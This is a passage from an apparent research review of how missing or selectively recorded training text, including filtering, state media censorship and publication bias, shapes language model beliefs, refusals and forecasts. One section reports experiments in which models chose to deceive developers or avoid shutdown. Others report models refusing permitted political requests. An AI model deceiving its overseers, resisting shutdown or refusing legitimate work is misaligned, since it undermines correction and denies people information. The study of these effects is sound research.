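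Recovery also fails on problems that look easy. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answered in German, one answered only "yes" or "no" and was always wrong, and one used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed GPT-4o examples of one chatbot's answers, presented as GPT-4o's own, and asked it for its name. It reliably recognised only the German speaker. Seeing words that began with vowels made it less likely to name the right chatbot. The training had included all the information the model needed, but the model did not use it consistently.

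### How many traces remain, and where they point

Whether a model recovers a missing fact seems to depend on how many clues remain in the text and whether they point to the same conclusion. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a plant had a severe accident last year. The remaining documents contain five independent clues, such as an unexplained shutdown or a sudden change of manager, each twice as likely to appear if there was an accident. Together they raise the probability to 89%. If the company hides four of the five, the last one raises it to only 33%.

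If the company also publishes two reassuring statements, and the model gives each one equal weight in the opposite direction, the probability drops to 11%. With all three clues, the model's estimate is less accurate than it was with none.

The experiments support the first half of this account fairly well. Oji and colleagues and Nadkarni and colleagues both found that the more indirect mentions they removed, the less the models learned. Filters meant to remove a subject completely also leave a good deal of it behind. According to *DETER* (2026), a filter set to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones would leave 15% of medical documents in the training text, and even a few such documents can quickly improve a model's ability to predict medical text. Rathi and Radford found that adding a few errors to an accurate filter made it much less effective. They also note that GPT-2 learned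 some basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

Researchers have tested the direction of the traces less often. Wu and colleagues found that mixing in reactions based on a second belief weakened the effect of the first. Nobody had tampered with the evidence in the coin and city experiments, so their results probably overestimate how well models would recover a real secret.

It's also unclear how much more a large model could recover. Filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that this could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples the filter misses. The largest models in any of the filtering experiments above had about seven billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models have.

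### Removing only the unfavourable cases

Removing a subject is different from recording only its favourable cases. The company in the earlier example had 100 severe and 900 mild incidents. If a filter meant to remove all writing about incidents missed 15% of it regardless of severity, 15 severe and 135 mild reports would remain. A model could correctly learn from these that 10% of incidents are severe. A model trained on the managers' 455 reports would have three times as many examples but would learn that 1.1% are severe.

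The second model would also be harder to correct. A model trained without medical text may have some internal sign that medical questions are unfamiliar, which developers can use to train it to decline them. But a model trained on the managers' reports has been trained on plenty of text about incidents at the company, so questions about those incidents would not produce that sign.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A belief about how often companies have accidents falls between the two. It concerns a fact about the world, but a model could draw it from thousands of documents that each describe a single case.

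The coin task would make a simple test of selective recording. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and researchers delete half of the tails from the training documents. Of every 100 flips, 70 heads and 15 tails remain, so a model that learned perfectly from the text would put the chance of heads at 82%. The researchers could then add a document explaining that half of the tails are missing, and see whether the model corrects its estimate. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, or one that removes only the unfavourable cases from text about a real subject and then asks a model how common those cases are.

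Several related experiments have added text to a model's training rather than removed it. Some added one-sided text, such as state-scripted news, and others added failed results to make up for missing ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes asking existing models to predict the results of completed clinical trials, but that would not isolate the effect of missing text.

Nadkarni and colleagues changed the balance of men and women in documents about certain professions. Their models had interpreted sentences about these professions more accurately when the pronoun matched the stereotype, such as "he" for a job that mostly men do. The researchers switched the stereotypical pronouns in the documents to the other gender and briefly retrained the models, which then showed less bias for both male and female stereotypes. The documents still covered the same professions, so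 the change came from the gender of the people doing the jobs. This supports the idea that selective recording can shift a model's predictions, although the researchers altered cases, whereas a secretive company would leave them out.

The best evidence on favourable accounts comes from text about AI itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they have read so many stories in which AI does. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

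- One read ordinary text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- One read text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the total.
- One read ordinary text plus invented stories and articles about AI behaving badly.
- One read ordinary text plus invented stories and articles about AI behaving well.

The additions made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

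| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained without text on the subject chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, presumably because it relied on what it had learned about people or about good behaviour in general. Removing the subject therefore did not leave the model neutral. Adding invented favourable accounts had a much larger effect, which extended to situations those accounts did not cover.

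Tice and colleagues also combined the two changes, removing most ordinary discussion of AI and adding only accounts of good behaviour. This comes closer than the other experiments to a record that contains only favourable cases. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained on the good accounts alongside ordinary text, so the unfavourable text made little difference once there was enough favourable text about similar situations.

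This does not show that the model believed AI rarely misbehaves. The questions tested what the model would choose, and a model could choose well while still expecting other AI systems to behave badly. Asking it how often AI systems deceive their developers would have tested that belief directly. The invented accounts also often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, whereas a company that publishes only its successes would probably not mention that its AI had considered one. The researchers trained each version only once because training is expensive.

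The differences partly survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about good behaviour. But the model pretrained on extra accounts of bad behaviour now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that was plainly described in the pretraining text. If that is right, leaving bad cases out of the record could make a model harder to correct later.

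## Audits of models trained on censored media

Nobody has published an experiment that removes only the unfavourable text about a subject from a model's training data. Government censorship comes close, because censors mainly remove such text and leave the rest. It is also the best-studied case of deliberate omission affecting commercial language models. But governments that suppress criticism usually publish praise as well, which is what researchers have mostly measured.

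The largest investigation is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It consists of six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

### Official wording in the training data

The Chinese government gives newspapers scripted articles to print, and an app called Xuexi Qiangguo distributes approved news. Waight and colleagues collected about 620,000 different articles from these two sources and searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web pages. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an official article. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a shared source, and the other assistant put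 the figure at 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

The researchers also report that matches with state media were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the gap, because they counted copied wording for state media but only web addresses for Wikipedia. When they also searched for wording copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was about 12.

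Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or Chinese news site. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with an official article, and Waight and colleagues think standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. Blocking official sites would therefore leave most of this text in place. This matters to any developer who tries to offset censorship by filtering, as one has done with Russian-language text.

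The second study looked for signs of official text in what commercial models write. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the official articles and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

This is good evidence that the models had trained on official language. But some of the phrases were slogans that can appear on all kinds of pages, such as a formula about being guided by "Xi Jinping Thought". The test also can't reveal what the training data lacked.

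### Training a model on official news

To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. Each copy received up to 64,000 extra documents of one kind:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
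- general Chinese web text that did not match the official articles

All the copies then received the same chat training in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions about Chinese politics and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, as did a copy trained on general web text, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democracy. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

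This experiment is the paper's best evidence that official news can cause favourable answers, because the researchers chose the training text. It probably exaggerates the effect, since the last text a model trains on tends to influence it most. Waight and colleagues present it as showing a plausible mechanism and don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, including the general web text. People had written much of that text under censorship, so missing criticism may explain part of the shift. Ordinary patriotism or the model getting better at Chinese might also explain part of it. The experiment added text in every case, so it can't separate these causes.

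### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from official Chinese text, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer had been in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

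With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the wider gap, so larger models did not seem to correct for the slant. The gap also appeared with 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which national pride alone would not easily explain.

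The comparison measures a difference between two answers and doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. If journalists writing in English concentrate on China's failings, some of the difference comes from their coverage.

It also can't detect anything that is missing in both languages, such as a factory explosion that Chinese censors suppressed and no foreign reporter heard about. The experiment with Persian text suggests that even if English newspapers had covered the explosion, a model might not carry the fact over into Chinese.

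### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because one government can influence much of the text in such a language. They put roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

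The less free the press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest media, the two languages were about even, or the national language was slightly less favourable.

The researchers acknowledge that this result is a correlation. The gap could come mainly from the English text, if foreign journalists write more critically about Turkmenistan than about Denmark. The pattern held when the team replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet in the Chinese comparison. This makes English-language journalism alone an unlikely explanation, though Spanish-language reporters may also be critical of Turkmenistan.

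The pattern didn't appear when the team asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages, so these languages don't simply produce more favorable answers about every country. But countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth, how much people publish online and what they would say about politics if nobody censored them.

The models in the paper are now old because *Nature* took almost a year and a half to review it. When the paper came out, the researchers repeated the analyses on the newest models, as they report in the Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Across 38 countries, GPT-5.5 still tended to give more favourable answers in the national language where the press was less free. Across the newer models, the correlation with press freedom was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation.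 The newer models also completed the official phrases much more often than the older ones had.

### Added praise or missing criticism

A government can make the written record more favourable by adding praise or by removing criticism, and a test of tone can give the same result for both. Suppose writers would freely publish 100 articles about a leader, 50 critical and 50 favourable. If censors remove 40 of the critical articles, 10 of the remaining 60 are critical, or 17%. If the government instead leaves all 100 in place and publishes 200 more favourable ones, 50 of 300 are critical, which is also 17%.

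A model might describe a leader equally warmly whether 40 of 50 critical articles were deleted from its training data or all 50 were kept and praise was added. But if a scandal appeared only in those 40 articles, the model could learn about it only if they were kept. Questions about particular censored facts would therefore reveal more about missing text than questions about whether a leader is good or bad.

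Waight and colleagues measure added text much more directly than missing text. They could count official phrases in CulturaX, but nobody can count the articles that Chinese journalists decided not to write. In Good Authority, the researchers point out that if a country bans criticism of its government, the training data may contain less of it. They admit that it is hard to know whether this explains their results, but say that although none of the studies proves the case alone, together they "make a compelling argument".

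That reply is persuasive for the general claim that state control of the media affects what models say. Foreign journalism could explain the result for the 37 countries but not the Llama experiment, and that experiment's artificial training can't explain the answers of commercial models. The reply is less persuasive about the effect of missing criticism, because none of the six studies varied how much criticism was missing. Combining them therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from its absence.

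### Comparisons closer to missing text

In an earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), team members Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows Chinese censorship rules, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government regularly blocks but does not edit. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Words with similar neighbours get similar numbers, so researchers can measure whether "democracy" is closer to favourable adjectives or unfavourable ones.

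Word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias had very different associations for democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history. Words like "democracy" had less favourable associations in the Baidu version. Yang and Roberts then used each set of embeddings in programs that classified news headlines by tone, and the programs classified some headlines differently.

This design comes closer to testing the effect of missing text, because Baidu Baike lacks whole pages that Wikipedia has. But the method still needs some text, and Baidu Baike contained too little about some dissidents for the researchers to detect a slant either way, so the most thorough censorship was the hardest to measure. The two encyclopedias also have different contributors, who might have written different things even without censorship. And word embeddings are much simpler than current language models,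 which can use whole passages.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked popular models identical questions in simplified and traditional Chinese characters. Mainland China mostly uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. Keeping the questions in one language avoids differences that translation can introduce. To help compare the answers, the researchers also trained a classifier that distinguished censored Chinese text from uncensored text with 91% accuracy. They found signs of censorship in every model they tested.

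In one example, ChatGPT answered a question about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, in both simplified and traditional characters. The answer in simplified characters described music, dance and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in traditional characters described surveillance, forced indoctrination in camps and accusations of genocide. The first answer omitted the camps altogether, which resembles a gap in the record more than a difference in tone would.

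But the same model produced both answers, so it had learned about the camps from some of its training text. The silence in mainland writing apparently affected when the model mentioned them. A model can therefore leave a fact out of one answer and state it in another. The difference between the answers could also reflect ordinary differences of opinion between the mainland, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

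### Refusals that developers teach

A model may also omit something because its developer trained it to. Chinese developers have strong reasons to do this. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the rules require them to keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and to register public services with the internet regulator before launch. A chat service can also block an answer with software outside the model, as *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* describes. To a user, any of these omissions can look as if the model doesn't know the answer.

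In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tried to examine the reasoning behind the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, they asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They also asked about 20 less sensitive topics for comparison.

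The service blocked four of the 646 topics and returned a blank response for eight more (1.9% in total). For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with the comparison topics.

If a model's reasoning includes a fact that its answer leaves out, missing training text can't explain the omission. Qiu and colleagues found keywords in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that were missing from its answers, but those keywords came from the questions, so the reasoning may have contained them only because it restated what the user asked. The audit therefore shows that DeepSeek-R1 avoided these subjects, but not how much it had learned about them.

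The results for historical topics are the most puzzling. About a quarter of these topics triggered some form of censorship, yet the answers across the group stayed close to what one would expect from the model's reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model's training text was biased, that something also filtered the reasoning, or both, but they can't tell which from their data.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, the language of the question should probably have mattered more. But Chinese developers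 may also use different training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

Refusals in English are harder to blame on missing text. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused 90.3% of English requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign subjects. Plenty of criticism of China is available in English. A model that had never learned about a subject would also be more likely to give a vague or wrong answer than to refuse.

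American models refuse in similar ways. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Ten models, nearly all American, refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Claude was trained on so much English text that it had surely encountered criticism of Xi.

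*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models to test methods for recovering what a model won't state. If a method brings out a correct and specific account of a suppressed event, the training data must have contained some information about it. When nothing comes out, the fact may be missing from the data, or the method may have failed.

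### State media in small languages

Official outlets are a small part of the Chinese text online because there is so much of it, but in a smaller language, one government's media can supply much of what a model learns from. To measure this, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media pages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, they report finding 118 million pages in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether a government controlled each outlet.

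| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

The Norwegian and Māori figures show that a high share of state media need not mean censorship. State-controlled outlets in a language may also belong to a foreign government. The database that Li and colleagues used now classes Radio Free Asia, an American government broadcaster with a Uyghur service, as state-controlled, so the Uyghur figure may include its reports on the camps as well as Chinese official news.

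The shares also probably understate the amount of official wording, because Li and colleagues counted only pages at the outlets' own web addresses. By that method, state media supply 0.2% of Chinese pages, but Waight and colleagues found official wording in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, most of them on other sites. If official text spreads the same way in Belarusian or Khmer, it could make up considerably more of the training data than the table shows.

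These figures don't measure how many independent articles a free press would have published. A model could learn a more distorted picture from a language with 5% official text and hardly any independent journalism than from one with 10% official text and a lively opposition press.

Searching the web for an answer may not help either. Li and colleagues had four older models answer questions about disputed territories after retrieving articles from state media. When a model was asked a question in one country's language and read only that country's articles, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles written for foreign readers had the strongest effect.

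Independent text can also disappear from training data without any censorship. In English web text, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, although state media never exceeded about 0.6% of all pages. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but the 2022 classifications show a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. They attribute the steep increase since late 2024 mainly to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Independent outlets blocked these programs far more than controlled ones did, so less and less of their journalism is available to the models, though readers can still access it.

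## Unpublished results and what models expect of experiments

Unpublished studies are sometimes easier to count than the articles that Chinese journalists never wrote, because a registry or funding programme may list a study before anyone knows its result. Researchers can find out how each listed study ended and compare those results with the published ones. They can then check whether the success rate a language model predicts for experiments is closer to the published rate or the actual one.

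### The size of the file drawer

TESS, an American programme that began in 2002, runs survey experiments for social scientists chosen by competition. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed up 221 of its experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. Franco and colleagues called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

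| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Strong results were published 62% of the time and null results 21% of the time. Null results made up 22% of all the experiments but, because of this gap, only 9% of the published ones. Someone who read only the published papers would see nearly six strong results for every null one, although the programme had produced about two. An analyst who knew that strong results were three times as likely to be published could correct for this, as in the company example, but readers can't learn that ratio from the papers alone.

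Authors never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results, so no journal could have rejected them. Of the 17 null results that authors did write up, 10 were published, compared with 56 of the 87 strong results that authors wrote up. The difference was not significant. Giving AI developers access to the papers journals rejected would therefore recover at most 7 of the 38 unpublished null results.

Franco and colleagues also classified 26 emails from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen researchers thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting, and nine had given priority to other projects. They chose not to write up their results, but they were not trying to keep them secret. Two researchers whose experiments had failed later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with results from smaller, less representative samples.

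Published papers leave results out too. The same three researchers later studied published psychology experiments and found that about 70% did not report every outcome on the questionnaire. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones.

Some journals now offer "registered reports", where the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the registered reports.

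Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the difference. But scientists may also choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, so unpublished results may not account for all 52 percentage points. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a smaller difference when they compared ordinary psychology papers with "preregistered" ones, whose authors had stated their plans in advance. Results were positive in 79% of the ordinary papers and 64% of the preregistered ones, and the median effect sizes were 0.36 and 0.16 respectively.

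### The argument that models inherit this optimism

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that a model trained mostly on successful experiments will learn that most experiments succeed, and may misjudge which lines of research are worth pursuing. The reasoning is the same as for the model trained on the managers' reports. The argument is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it does not test it on any model.

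The paper proposes two tests. In the first, researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give several models what was known when each trial began, and ask them for the probability of success. In the second, they would add records of related trials to the prompt and see which records improved the forecasts. The paper predicts that adding only successful trials would make the forecasts worse.

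Researchers should score the first test by comparing the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded. The paper predicts that models will give high probabilities of success to trials that failed, but even a calibrated model would look wrong if researchers checked only the failures. The same would happen if they checked only companies with hidden incidents.

The AUC, one of the proposed measures, can't detect optimism. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. If a model added 20 percentage points to every forecast, the order of the forecasts would stay the same, and so would the AUC.

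Models can also learn about failure from text that discusses it in general terms. According to published research cited in the paper, over 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. A model may therefore know that most drugs fail even if it has read few reports of particular failures. But it may not use that knowledge when someone describes a promising new drug.

### Checking the null result gap

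Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on the problem. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when somebody repeats the study:

gap = P(presented as successful | published) − P(true or replicates | published)

For psychology, Chauhan calculates a gap of 56 percentage points by subtracting 36% from 92%. The 36% comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, while the 92% is an assumption. According to *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026), a large project found similar replication rates in psychology and several other social sciences. Using this newer figure of about 50% instead of 36% would reduce the gap to about 42 points.

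Both terms of the gap concern published hypotheses, so despite its name, it doesn't count missing null results such as the 31 TESS experiments that nobody wrote up. Missing results can still affect the gap indirectly, because a literature that publishes lucky successes and omits failures will replicate poorly. But small samples and flexible analysis also produce findings that don't replicate, and Chauhan lists both among the causes of the gap.

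The estimate for drug discovery, 60 points, is rougher still. Chauhan bases it partly on a company's attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, which succeeded for 11 (21%). If the literature presented 92% of hypotheses as successful, as Chauhan supposes for psychology, the gap would be 71 points. Chauhan describes all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Chauhan then considers AI systems that do research by themselves. Such a system might favour positive results when it retrieves papers, when it summarises them and when it judges which ideas to pursue. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18, and concludes that the system could more than double the distortion.

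The multiplication is correct, but nobody measured the multipliers in a working system. Chauhan chose them with related findings in mind:

- The 1.4 for retrieval draws on the 40-point difference in publication rates at TESS, although publishing a paper and retrieving it are different steps.
- The 1.3 for writing draws on a study in which models overgeneralised scientific findings in 26% to 73% of summaries.
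- The 1.2 for judging draws partly on models' tendency to prefer whichever answer they see first, which has no obvious connection with positive results.

Chauhan also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't show a step reducing the bias. A step could reduce it if, for instance, a model remembers that a famous finding failed to replicate.

Chauhan also uses the same symbol for two definitions of the index. The first is the product of the three multipliers, 2.18. The second multiplies that product by the gap of 0.56 to get 1.22. Chauhan explains that 1.22 is not a probability and that it describes a system with little pressure left to represent failure.

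But the gap can't exceed 100 points, so no AI system could make a gap of 56 points 2.18 times as large. If 36% of the hypotheses are true and the system presents every hypothesis, true or false, as successful, the gap is 64 points, only 1.14 times the original. If the system also picked only false hypotheses, the gap would reach 100 points, or 1.79 times the original. An AI system may well make publication bias worse, but these calculations don't show by how much.

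### Predicted effects that are too large

In 2026, *Nature* published a large test of how well a model can predict the results of social science experiments. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. For each version of an experiment, they had GPT-4 answer the survey questions as a representative sample of Americans would. They took the difference in simulated answers between versions as the predicted effect.

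GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization alone doesn't explain it. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

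GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. A model can overestimate effects this way and still rank experiments perfectly. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation between predicted and real effects is exactly 1.

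Publication bias could produce this error. If mostly large effects are published, a model will learn that effects are usually large. In Schäfer and Schwarz's comparison, the median effect in ordinary papers was also about twice as large as in preregistered papers. But the two ratios come from different sets of studies, and a simulation could double an effect for other reasons.

Simulated people may vary less than real people do. Researchers often standardise an effect by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers differ. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation among real people is 20 points, the standardised effect is 0.1. If the simulated people's answers vary half as much, the same 2 points give a standardised effect of 0.2. The model would then seem to exaggerate the message's influence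 even though it predicted the 2-point rise correctly.

This explanation works only for standardised effects. Simulated people may also be too attentive. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 4 points among people who take it in, but half of the real participants skim past it. The average effect is then 2 points, while a model that processes the whole message for every simulated person would predict 4.

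In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from individual participants in 210 experiments to make simulated answers more realistic. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions became 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers. Models without this training therefore reproduce that distribution imperfectly, whatever they have learned from scientific papers. The individual answers could also teach a model realistic effect sizes, so it would be useful to know whether this training shrinks exaggerated effects.

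The exaggeration also differs between models. In *LLMs in the Lab*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all correctly predicted the direction of the effects in a maths task and a social judgment task. Gemini consistently overestimated the size of the effects, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. If these systems learned from much the same scientific literature, the literature alone can't explain the difference. But Perplexity is built around web search, so it may have had information the others lacked.

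Tests against published findings are less informative about optimism. *The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects. If 96% of published hypotheses succeed, a model that always predicted success would also do very well on such a test. To detect inherited optimism, researchers need a test that includes experiments whether or not they worked.

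### Stated probabilities before and after post-training

A model's optimism could also come from the way its developer trained it to answer. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 invented situations, such as somebody taking an exam. Each model estimated the probability of the good outcome and, in a separate question, the probability of the bad one. The two should add up to 100%. The researchers scored the models, in percentage points, with this formula:

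Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

The paper classes fourteen of the models as optimistic, with scores between 4.2 and 16.6, and classes Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) as pessimistic.

These labels are misleading because the formula, which is equivalent to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, treats good and bad outcomes alike. A model scores 20 whether it gives success 70% and failure 50% or the reverse. A model that gave every plan a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero, even if it were far too optimistic.

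GPT-5.4-mini scored 13.1, but it gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model's probabilities were too high for both. Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards bad outcomes, giving them about 49% and good ones about 43%. The situations are invented, so there are no real outcomes to check that lean against.

The benchmark is more useful for showing how much post-training can change a model's stated probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training. The score fell for all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose for all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Before post-training, six of the 11 models had positive scores and five had negative ones, but some of these scores are unreliable. For example, two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time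 at that stage.

If post-training can move stated probabilities this far, and in opposite directions, a finished model's optimism about experiments is weak evidence about the papers it learned from. Researchers should also test the model as it was before post-training. They would also need to vary the question, because the same models' scores changed sign when Cho and Koshiyama asked them to recommend a course of action or to weigh opportunities against risks.

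### Forecasts of whether cancer trials finish

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a test much like the first one that *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposed, except that the models had to predict whether a trial would finish, not whether the treatment would work. Fezzi took 675 Phase 3 (large, late-stage) cancer trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. All had started after 2015, and 75.4% had finished. Four models saw each trial's design without its name or registry number and estimated the probability that it would finish.

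| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 |

All four models expected too few trials to finish. This doesn't rule out inherited optimism, because a trial that runs to the end and finds the drug useless counts as completed, and trials also stop for reasons unrelated to the drug. Among the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full sample of 2,366, the reported reason was efficacy or futility for only 15.7% and trouble enrolling patients for 28.1%. A model could greatly overestimate how well cancer drugs work and still expect too few trials to finish because it underestimates how many recruit enough patients.

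The sample may also overstate the share of trials that finish, because Fezzi included only trials that had posted results. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 trials finish and 350 stop early, and that 80% of the finished trials post results but only half of the stopped ones do. The registry would then hold results for 520 finished trials and 175 stopped ones, a completion rate of about 75%. A model's forecast of 66% would look too pessimistic against that sample, although it would be nearly right for all 1,000 trials.

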